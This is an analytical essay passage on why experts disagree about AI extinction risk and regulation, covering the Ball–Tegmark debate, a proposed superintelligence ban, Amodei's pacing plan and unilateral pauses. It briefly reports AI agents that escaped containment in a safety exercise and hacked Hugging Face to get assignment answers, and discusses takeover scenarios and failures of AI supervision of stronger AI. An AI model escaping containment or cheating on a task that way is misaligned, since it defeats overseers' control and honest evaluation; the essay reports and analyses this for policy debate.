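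Ball's estimate leaves out outcomes that Tegmark's includes. While they were defining doom, Tegmark asked whether a permanent dictatorship like the one in *1984* would count. Ball gave a number only for takeover with mass death, and said that other bad outcomes seemed far more plausible to him. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he compared future AI systems to "the market", which nobody fully directs, and wasn't sure whether to call that a loss of control. His estimate might have been well above 0.01% if it had covered the same outcomes as Tegmark's.

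These corrections narrow the gap but don't close it, since Ball clearly thinks a hostile takeover is very unlikely and Tegmark doesn't. Shapira twice misstated Ball's figure as 0.1%. This doesn't change the result for the hypothetical ban in the threshold calculation, because both figures are below the 0.45% at which that ban becomes worthwhile.

In a recap after the debate, Shapira said Tegmark's and Ball's policies were "totally downstream" of their p(doom), and that if both put it at 25% or 40% they would start proposing similar policies. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, thinks how plausible someone finds losing control is probably the best single predictor of their views on AI governance. Wiblin may well be right, but as with the correlations in the opinion surveys, a good predictor isn't necessarily a crux.

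Ball named a different crux. He said Tegmark wanted preemptive regulation, in which some group must approve superintelligence before anyone builds it, while Ball wanted mostly reactive regulation. This accurately describes their policy disagreement, but finding a crux in CFAR's sense requires looking at why Ball rejects advance approval.

### Ball's objections at a 20% risk

Ball gave four main reasons for opposing a ban or an approval system. If he came to believe that AI had a 20% chance of taking over and killing most people unless governments restricted it, some of those reasons would matter much less.

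Ball worried that a legal definition of superintelligence would cover too much. He described an AI that had solved most of the open problems in mathematics, was speeding up AI research, and was better than any human at programming and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily be dangerous. But legislators who couldn't agree on a definition might ban whatever came two generations after the current model. If the extinction risk were 0.01%, banning this system would sacrifice a lot for almost no benefit. If the risk were 20%, the ban would probably be worth it, unless the system would also have lengthened people's lives enormously, as in Jones's growth model. A definition that missed the dangerous systems would be a serious flaw at any level of risk, but Ball didn't raise that objection.

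Ball also expected interest groups to capture the regulator, because AI threatens many established businesses and professions, which would use an approval system to keep it out. His example was the FDA, which tests drugs for their average effect on large groups of patients. Ball argues that this system handles diseases such as cancer badly, because they differ so much between patients that they need personalised treatments, and that the people who run expensive clinical trials have an interest in keeping it as it is. This objection is much weaker if the risk is 20%, because blocking too many models wastes a lot of their benefits but doesn't make a takeover more likely. Ball did say that requiring approval in advance could also make AI less safe, and if so, a higher risk would strengthen his case. But the FDA example doesn't support this claim, because it is about patients missing out on better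 treatments.

The danger of a state monopoly is harder to dismiss. Ball argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. Under a ban, only a group with official permission could do that work, and the group might become a government monopoly or a global cartel. This relates to his greatest fear about AI, which is that a small elite will control the most powerful technology, a protected class will live off legal privileges, and a large underclass will have little say over anything. He called this "very likely" and thought that licensing and many other kinds of regulation made it substantially more likely.

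A ban that halved a 20% risk would remove 10 percentage points. If Ball thought such a tyranny was as bad as extinction, he should still reject the ban if it made tyranny more than 10 points more likely. If he thought tyranny was half as bad, the limit would be 20 points. Since he already thinks tyranny is very likely and sensitive to regulation, it wouldn't be absurd for him to expect a 10-point increase. At his actual risk estimate, the ban would remove only 0.005 points, and almost any increase in the chance of tyranny would outweigh that. A higher risk estimate would therefore greatly weaken this objection, but might not defeat it. Some supporters of the Statement also fear concentrated power, but in the hands of AI companies. According to Tegmark, they think that if people had to live on handouts from these companies, a few people in San Francisco would hold more power than anyone in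 history.

Ball's last objection was that a ban would slow America down while other countries carried on. If Chinese companies would build superintelligence anyway, this objection holds whether the extinction risk is 20% or 0.01%. Tegmark thinks they wouldn't. He says countries are competing for economic and military dominance, which they can win with AI tools that people control. He distinguishes this from a race to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he calls a suicide race, and argues that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. His evidence includes a story Elon Musk told him about warning senior Chinese officials of this danger in 2023, shortly before China issued its first AI rules. The story is second-hand, and the timing may be a coincidence.

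Whether the objection about China still holds also depends on why Ball's estimate had risen. If new evidence had convinced everyone that the risk was 20%, Chinese leaders would have their own reasons to stop, and a treaty would be easier to reach. If Ball had merely come to find a philosophical argument more persuasive, China's plans would not change. China doesn't seem to be his main concern anyway, because he said that losing the race would be bad but wasn't his nightmare.

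So Shapira is partly right. At a 20% risk, Ball would lose most of his case about definitions and regulatory capture and have much more reason to accept an approval system. He could still consistently oppose a ban if he expected it to lead to tyranny or expected China to ignore it.

### The Supreme Court vote and the light requirement

Ball then described a form of advance approval whose outcome wouldn't worry him. The Supreme Court would have to vote in public on every new frontier model, and the only question would be whether the model was likely to take over the world. Ball said he wouldn't support this law, "for a lot of reasons", but he expected all nine justices to vote no every time, so every model would be released.

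Ball feared the law that legislators would pass instead. A panel that included union representatives might have to decide whether a model was good for the economy or could put people out of work, and it might reject a very useful model for reasons unrelated to takeover. Tegmark agreed that people had signed the Statement for many different reasons. But he separated whether to have safety standards from what they should cover, and said he would be very happy to start with "one very light requirement". Before releasing a model, a company would have to make a good quantitative case that the model wouldn't overthrow the US government.

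Tegmark's requirement is much closer to Ball's imaginary vote than to the Statement. The requirement and the vote would both apply before release and cover only takeover, and they differ mainly in the burden of proof. In Ball's vote, a judge could honestly say that a model with a 20% chance of taking over the world wasn't "likely" to do so, and the model would pass. It would surely fail Tegmark's requirement, but so might a perfectly safe model whose developer couldn't prove that it was safe. Ball had already objected to making companies prove a negative. Tegmark says the builders of a nuclear plant must show that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, which suggests a compromise. A numerical limit like that would be stricter than "likely" without demanding certainty, but nobody knows how to calculate the risk from AI with similar confidence.

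Tegmark's offer is also much weaker than the ban he was defending. The Statement would prohibit developing superintelligence, while the light requirement would apply only when a company wanted to release it. If an AI began improving itself uncontrollably inside a company's data centre, a check before release would come too late. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself, and said he could be open to developers giving guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the details.

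The two are much closer on a first step than their p(doom) estimates of 0.01% and 90% suggest. Ball's low estimate helps explain why a narrow vote wouldn't worry him, since he expects every model to pass. But he resists an actual approval system because he doesn't believe it would stay narrow. That is a prediction about American politics, and he could hold it whatever he thought the extinction risk was. A law that made it hard to widen the regulator's mandate would therefore address more of his concerns than another argument about p(doom).

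### Expecting superintelligence without expecting extinction

Ball told 80,000 Hours that something he would call superintelligence was at least 80% likely within 20 years, and perhaps 90%. In the same answer, he called the chance of a model going rogue and becoming an enemy of humanity "quite low". If his 0.01% covers the same 20 years and a takeover would require superintelligence, he must think that superintelligence, once built, has only about a 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 9,000 chance of taking over and killing large numbers of people. Tegmark said he was concerned about superintelligence whether it arrived in three years or ten. The two therefore disagree about what would happen after someone built a superintelligence, and timelines are not a double crux for them.

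Ball gave several reasons for optimism. He doubts that intelligence alone can solve every problem, such as designing working nanomachines without experiments. An AI would need access to the physical world, which takes years to provide. The US Navy, for example, has nuclear submarines it won't retire until the 2050s. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but thinks limited computing power and diminishing returns will keep the process from accelerating out of control. He thinks an AI seeking power would have little reason to use violence. Companies have been the most successful conquerors of the modern era, he argued, and people tend to be smartest when they find deals that benefit everyone.

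Several replies suggest that Ball underrates what a superintelligence could do. Tegmark pointed out that humans have always been involved in using technology to improve technology, and have kept progress slow. Machines that think 100 times faster than people and copy what they learn instantly might make more progress in a month than humans would in 1,000 years. If they could also run mines and build robot factories, they would no longer need people. That weakens Ball's argument about trade. Companies trade with people because people have something to offer and conquest is expensive, and neither has to be true for such machines. Wiblin added that an AI might not have to fight for power. If competition pushed governments to hand most military decisions to the AI, it would already control the weapons. Ball answered that the armed forces were having trouble adopting AI at all, and that political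 leaders would want to make the important decisions themselves.

Ball's points about submarines and factories are good reasons to doubt that AI could take over overnight. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it ever could, because he expects AI systems to be connected to much more machinery in 20 years. He also admitted to a "pretty high degree of uncertainty" about what would happen once AI could do research entirely on its own, which is hard to reconcile with a figure as low as 0.01%. But Tegmark's replies are also far from enough to support 90%. They show that a takeover is possible, and his estimate rests partly on a paper he wrote with MIT students about using AI systems to supervise more capable ones. He said control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario, but the paper tested only one family of methods, and researchers may find better ones.

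Even if these replies persuaded Ball, he might not change his mind about policy. He told Wiblin that he would bet his own money on his forecasts, but that being 60% or 70% confident wasn't enough to recommend laws affecting many other people. He said that even as emperor of the world he wouldn't take some steps he suspects may be necessary, because he distrusts his own intuitions. Rules are also hard to undo, and he fears that acting too early could bring about the future people want to avoid. Wiblin replied that waiting for clarity could mean acting too late, and that a good doctor uses everything they know, including hunches, when advising a patient.

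Ball supports acting early when he thinks a threat is well understood. He supports replacing today's encryption before quantum computers can break it, since mathematicians know which methods are vulnerable and what to replace them with. He also changed his mind about frontier AI after trying o1-preview, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, which OpenAI released about a month after SB 1047's final amendments. He concluded that superhuman mathematics and programming were in sight. He gives this as one of the reasons he supported SB 53 a year later, along with a better understanding between him and the bill's supporters. SB 53 was also a lighter bill, so o1-preview doesn't fully explain his support. Still, Ball seems much more likely to respond to a demonstration than to an argument that his p(doom) should be higher.

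### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

When Ball and Tegmark debated, nobody had drafted a law that could be used to test the objection about definitions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and published on 23 September. Several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown that same month.

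The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These requirements resemble Tegmark's FDA for AI. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

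The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released before the bill, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so an AI that was only as good as people at many things would have counted. The bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. "Exceeds" is an improvement, but it still matters whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. Ball told 80,000 Hours that AI was arguably already better than the average human in many cognitive areas. The clause about disempowerment is closer to what Tegmark recommended,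 because it names the outcome to prevent.

The bill also contains a much broader ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the text. This ban covers "precursor" traits, meaning features of a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six of them. One is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies couldn't use one internally.

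When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI" and get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that companies are using now, as Reason points out. It would also outlaw the system Ball imagined, which speeds up AI research. The bill supports Ball's prediction that a legal definition would cover many things people want.

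The bill's definition is broad mostly because of its list of precursors, which legislators could narrow or remove while keeping the ban on systems capable of disempowering humanity. They would then need a way to tell whether a system had that capability, preferably before it was finished. A list of warning signs is one way to do this, and a person who put the risk at 20% might welcome a law that stopped development early. Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, so he doesn't seem to regard the lost benefits as trivial.

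The sponsors' case rests on more than extinction. Sanders has called AI an existential threat, but he also warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and of damage to democracy and the financial system. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), his announcement mentioned an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Some of the bill's supporters inside AI companies do emphasise the worst outcome. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path.

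Other people who take the danger seriously still oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but objects to a permanent ban by one country. Shapira lists Marcus's p(doom) as 1% to 2%, at least 100 times Ball's, though the two men may not be estimating the probability of the same event. The Statement's prohibition could end once scientists and the public were satisfied, while the bill sets no such conditions for its ban on superintelligence, so someone could sign the Statement and oppose the bill without changing their estimate of the risk.

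The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and in November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. That would avoid the long list of precursors, but it would have to define the term, which appears once in the present bill without explanation. Ball argued in the debate that every general-purpose technology improves itself in some sense, just as people use computers to design better computers. Tegmark agreed, and said the danger began when humans were no longer in the loop. A narrower law could try to draw its line there, by limiting how much of the research a company may hand over to AI.

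## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

Casar's narrower bill would have to specify how much AI research a company may hand over to AI. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested drawing that line by making a company that had trained a much more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei and many others warned in the second half of 2026 that the danger from AI was serious and close, but they disagreed about what to do. Their dispute is therefore a good test of how far agreement about the risk can resolve disagreements about regulation.

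### A letter, a resignation and two essays

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety.

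On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei's second essay followed on 30 November.

Few of these people gave a probability, and those who did differed widely. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, put the danger at more than 10% within a decade. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Both figures are far above 0.45%, the level at which the hypothetical $10 trillion ban becomes worthwhile. If the risk estimate were the only crux, people with estimates like these should want similar policies.

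### Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for his alarm. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, which he thought might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is hundreds of times the $500 million that counted as a critical harm under SB 1047, but far short of extinction. Part of his case for slowing down would therefore hold even if the risk of extinction were very low.

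He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

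Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law for frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei had already argued in June that frontier models should go through mandatory technical testing, as aircraft do. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

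The most specific part of the plan is the waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Amodei wants to prevent each model from building its successor without human involvement or understanding. He doesn't think AI can do this yet, but it may be able to soon. He argues that banning all use of AI in AI research would make little sense, because companies have used AI for years to write code and filter data.

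Anthropic itself adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

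Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

He now favours slowing down because of what researchers could do with the extra time. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would now be enough to reduce the risk greatly. In the threshold formula, r has risen, and that alone could have changed someone's mind about slowing AI, even if their estimate of p had stayed the same since 2023.

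### How much time the waits would buy

Olle Häggström, the mathematician who objected to Bostrom's paper on timing, shares Amodei's alarm but thinks his plan is hopelessly weak. After the September essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h and Häggström wanted to stop. After reading the sequel, Häggström raised his figure for Amodei's speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

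Häggström estimates the time gained by assuming that Anthropic builds six more generations of models before it loses the ability to stop them, and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each. The six waits then add 84 days. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, so the gain could be even smaller.

The same calculation for the longer waits gives about one to one and a half years. The resulting gain in safety depends on how quickly safety research progresses. The last two columns below use the rates of progress from Bostrom's model.

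| Wait after each model | Total over six models | Share of risk removed if safety work cuts it by 10% a year | Share removed if safety work halves it every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 2.4% | 15% |
| 60 days | 360 days | 10% | 50% |
| 90 days | 540 days | 14% | 64% |

If someone's initial risk estimate is 20%, six 90-day waits lower it by about 3 percentage points under the slower assumption and 13 under the faster one. So two people with the same initial estimate can disagree about whether the law is nearly useless or one of the best available if they differ on how well they expect safety research to go.

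The table probably overstates the delay. Companies could continue improving their models with older AI during each wait, and might have spent some of those days on testing anyway. But Anthropic's pledge covers only capabilities research, so safety researchers could use the new model from the first day, and the waits might be more productive than ordinary time.

Amodei says an extra year could make a large difference. His proposed law would provide roughly that much time, but his 14-day pledge would not. He is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks this is morally backwards because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

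Amodei and Häggström still disagree about risk, though a p(doom) would not reveal it. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", whereas Häggström thinks Amodei's plan would probably lead to catastrophe. They could agree on the danger of unrestrained racing and still disagree about how much of it would remain with evaluators, audits and waiting periods in place. This remaining risk seems to be a crux for Amodei, since he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But he doesn't say how much risk would count as unsafe, so it would be hard to hold him to that promise.

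### Whether one company should stop alone

In a LessWrong essay, Scott Alexander opposes a view he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". On this view, companies worried about alignment must stop building frontier AI even if their rivals continue, worried employees should resign, and worried countries should restrict AI even if other countries don't.

Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes Alexander's main argument to be that Plan A probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. Under Plan C, AI development continues and the companies that care most about safety do as well as they can. On this argument, if those companies stopped and their most worried employees left, people who care less about safety would be the ones carrying out Plan C.

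The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, accepts that AI might kill everyone, perhaps by evading other AI systems that monitor it and making biological weapons. He argues that companies can reduce this danger with expensive precautions, but only if they have a lead over their competitors. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post. Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.)

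A small calculation shows what this argument depends on. Let q be the chance that rivals follow a company that stops. If they follow, the risk falls by b, and if they don't, it rises by h. Stopping lowers the expected risk when

q × b > (1 − q) × h, or q > h / (b + h).

Suppose the risk is 20%, and that if a careful company stopped, it would fall to 10% if rivals followed and rise to 25% if they didn't. Stopping then makes sense if the chance of rivals following is above one third. Doubling all three risks, to 40%, 20% and 50%, leaves that threshold unchanged. So if people expect the same proportional effects, agreeing on the size of the danger won't resolve their disagreement about stopping alone. They need to compare their estimates of how rivals would react.

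The required chance of success also depends on the kind of pause. Geoffrey Irving, who co-founded the AI organisation Resolution, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a pause in which a company stops capability research but resumes if others don't join. Its researchers would work on alignment and products in the meantime, so the company wouldn't have to dismiss them. If such a pause raised the risk by only 1 percentage point when nobody followed, the required chance of success in the first example would fall from one third to one eleventh.

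Irving acknowledges that a company making such a promise would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone. Companies don't usually act on such evidence, so persuading one to pause conditionally may be no easier than persuading it to pause unconditionally. Irving's plan would at least let a company define the pause around its own teams and projects, without first negotiating a definition that suits every competitor.

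Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that Plan A may well fail, and calls this Alexander's best point. But he tentatively expects reasonable forms of SURA to help, on balance, even with Plan C, and he thinks resignations obviously help to raise the alarm. The remaining question is an empirical one about politics, namely whether Coxon's departure brought a binding law closer. If it did, it may have done more good than anything he could have done by staying. If it only removed a worried person from Anthropic, Alexander is right.

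Some supporters of stopping don't rest their case on such predictions. Häggström's rule is unconditional. Mowshowitz, who says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences), still finds it close to evil to build something that might kill everyone. Someone who holds this rule need only believe that the risk is more than negligible. Learning that the risk was 10% instead of 50%, or that rivals would overtake them, wouldn't change their view.

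Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects to Plan C on different grounds. In his description, the safety-minded companies race to increase their lead, pause together when AI is about to become extremely dangerous, and release an aligned system just before anyone else catches up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) argues that this amounts to openly seeking dominance, because in both cases people decide they are the good side and therefore must get there first. Their opponents can reason the same way. Buterin wants people to follow principles that would still work well if everyone adopted them.

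According to Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander replied that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. Both men therefore want an agreement, but they disagree about what a worried company may do if it can't get one. A higher estimate of the risk would not settle that disagreement, though a successful pause would make it irrelevant.

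A letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) calls on all frontier companies to immediately negotiate a joint pacing agreement, verified by outside parties, while governments work on their own measures. The proposal avoids most of Decker's objection because the leading companies would not be pausing alone, but it would work only if the companies close behind them also signed.

### China and the cost of delay

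The argument about careless competitors also applies to countries. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China but keep its export controls, which are meant to preserve the American lead. He welcomes the two governments' hotline for reporting AI incidents. Buterin is more sympathetic to Chinese companies that release open-weight models, because he is uneasy about a small group in one country controlling such an important technology.

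People who worry about China have more reason to race if they think careful development could succeed than if they think nobody can control superintelligence. Suppose an American superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of extinction and a Chinese one 20%. If one of the two is certain to come first, building the American one first lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. If both would almost certainly kill everyone, the order hardly matters, and racing only makes extinction come sooner. The fear that China would use AI to dominate other countries doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, unless that risk is so high that probably nobody would survive.

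People who want to stop AI development also need to say when it could start again. Anthropic scheduled its delayed training for January and says it will postpone it further if the safety work isn't good enough. A waiting period ends after a fixed number of days unless an agency extends it. Häggström gives no condition for driving on in his analogy of a stopped car. A stop that never ended would give up everything AI might do for medicine.

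The harm from delay is personal for Amodei. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. At the daily death toll that Bostrom uses, 15.3 million people die in 90 days. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, delaying its arrival by 90 days would lead to about 1.5 million more deaths.

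That loss equals the expected deaths from a 0.019% chance of killing all 8 billion people. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, a 90-day delay removes 2.6% of it. The delay therefore prevents more deaths than it causes if the starting risk is above about 0.75%. It prevents roughly 13 times as many as it causes at Hubinger's figure of 10%, but causes more than seven times as many as it prevents at 0.1%. The calculation counts only deaths, and treats a death from illness and a death from extinction as equally bad. It suggests that the benefits of AI are a weak objection to a short delay for anyone who is seriously worried about extinction, but a strong one for a sceptic.

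A permanent stop differs from a pause because someone who puts the risk at 10% but believes AI could greatly extend everyone's life might prefer taking that risk to never having AI, as in Bostrom's model. Amodei's optimism about medicine therefore better explains why he opposes abandoning the technology than why he opposes a longer pause.

### Trust in the companies

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts the company's safety branding with what the nonprofit regards as an attempt to consolidate power. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that the nonprofit also says Anthropic promotes self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, lobbied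 to weaken safety bills, and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

The signatories disagree widely about AI. Max Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without strong regulation, while Gary Marcus's p(doom) is 1% to 2%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, both signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see danger in a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

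A shared estimate of extinction risk can't be what unites these people. The statement contains no call for a pause, a law or any other policy, which is presumably why Soares and Verdon could both sign it. Someone can oppose one company's power while wanting all AI companies to stop, or while wanting many more of them to compete.

The political scientist Dave Karpf also distrusts Amodei's position without dismissing the danger. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading that race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. The Straits Times reads the difference between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of investor pressure. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026)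 writes that the company is losing allies who helped create it.

However high someone thinks the risk is, a voluntary measure is worth less to them if they distrust the company. If there is a 50% chance that a company will abandon a pledge when it becomes expensive, the pledge removes about half as much risk as it would if the company were sure to keep it. Amodei's answer is to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access, who could see whether the company was keeping its word. He describes their role as verifying, reporting and helping with assessments. They couldn't order the company to stop, so a critic who doubts its motives still has a good reason to want a law.

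David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, distrusts the companies' interest in laws too. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The Center for AI Safety complains of almost the opposite, that Anthropic has made safety laws too weak. Both could be partly right, since a company might support the rules that suit it and resist the rest.

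Alexander answers a stronger version of Sacks's charge, in which companies exaggerate the danger to get favourable rules. He points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He adds that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei was worried about an AI arms race and looking for ways to make companies cooperate. People such as Coxon and Kokotajlo also gave up or risked large sums when they left to warn the public.

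This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of their proposals, because a sincere person can still support a rule that benefits their employer. Looking at each rule is a better test of those effects. Audits and embedded evaluators could burden small companies more than large ones, and export controls hold back Chinese competitors. The waiting period would mostly restrain whichever company was ahead. A trailing company whose model was no better than existing ones wouldn't have to wait, and could use the time to catch up.

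Whether capture is a decisive objection depends partly on the size of the extinction risk. Suppose Amodei's rules removed a tenth of that risk but let the leading companies overcharge Americans by $1 trillion over a decade. With all American lives valued at $4.4 quadrillion, as before, the rules would be worth that cost if the risk were above about 0.23%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore accept the overcharging, but someone who puts it at 0.1% should not. If captured regulators also stopped enforcing the rules, however, the share of the risk removed would fall towards zero, and no estimate of the risk could justify them.

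### The president and the premise

People who share Amodei's alarm mostly disagree about what would work. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* asks scholars from across the think tank both whether there is a threat at all and what would work against it. Decker thinks the threat is real but expects a pause by the leading companies to make it worse.

President Trump began by rejecting the threat, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" two days after Amodei's first essay, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax’* (2026). Unlike the arguments about China or regulatory capture, this argument depends entirely on the risk being low. If the danger is imaginary, a rule whose only purpose is to prevent it has costs and no benefits, however well officials design it.

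Trump later spoke more favourably of some precautions. In October he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The White House also produced an accord on superintelligence, which Amodei says recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

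These statements don't show that a new estimate of the risk changed the president's policy. He never gave a probability. He may have become more worried, but he also had political reasons to sound more cautious, since most Americans were concerned about AI and an election was approaching. The hotline with China came out of a state visit in September, the same month as the "hoax" remark, so at least one precaution came before he publicly took extinction seriously.

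The task force and the hotline also require little sacrifice, so he could accept them whatever he thought the risk was. A binding limit on AI development would be a better test, and he still opposed strong regulation in late November. His condition for guardrails concerned China, so evidence that Chinese companies would accept the same limit might change his position more than evidence that AI was dangerous.

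## Rules that take effect only when a stated danger appears

President Trump and Dario Amodei can agree on what should happen if a particular danger appears without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. An if-then commitment is a rule or promise that takes effect only when someone observes a stated capability or danger. People who expect the danger get a binding response to it, and those who don't expect it think they are agreeing to little more than some tests.

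Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He has since joined Anthropic, where he helps design the company's own commitments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

### How the rule works

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The rule starts with a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. In this example, the tripwire is a model's ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. He has in mind someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

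If a model has this ability, its developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user can't extract the advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it, because a thief could remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

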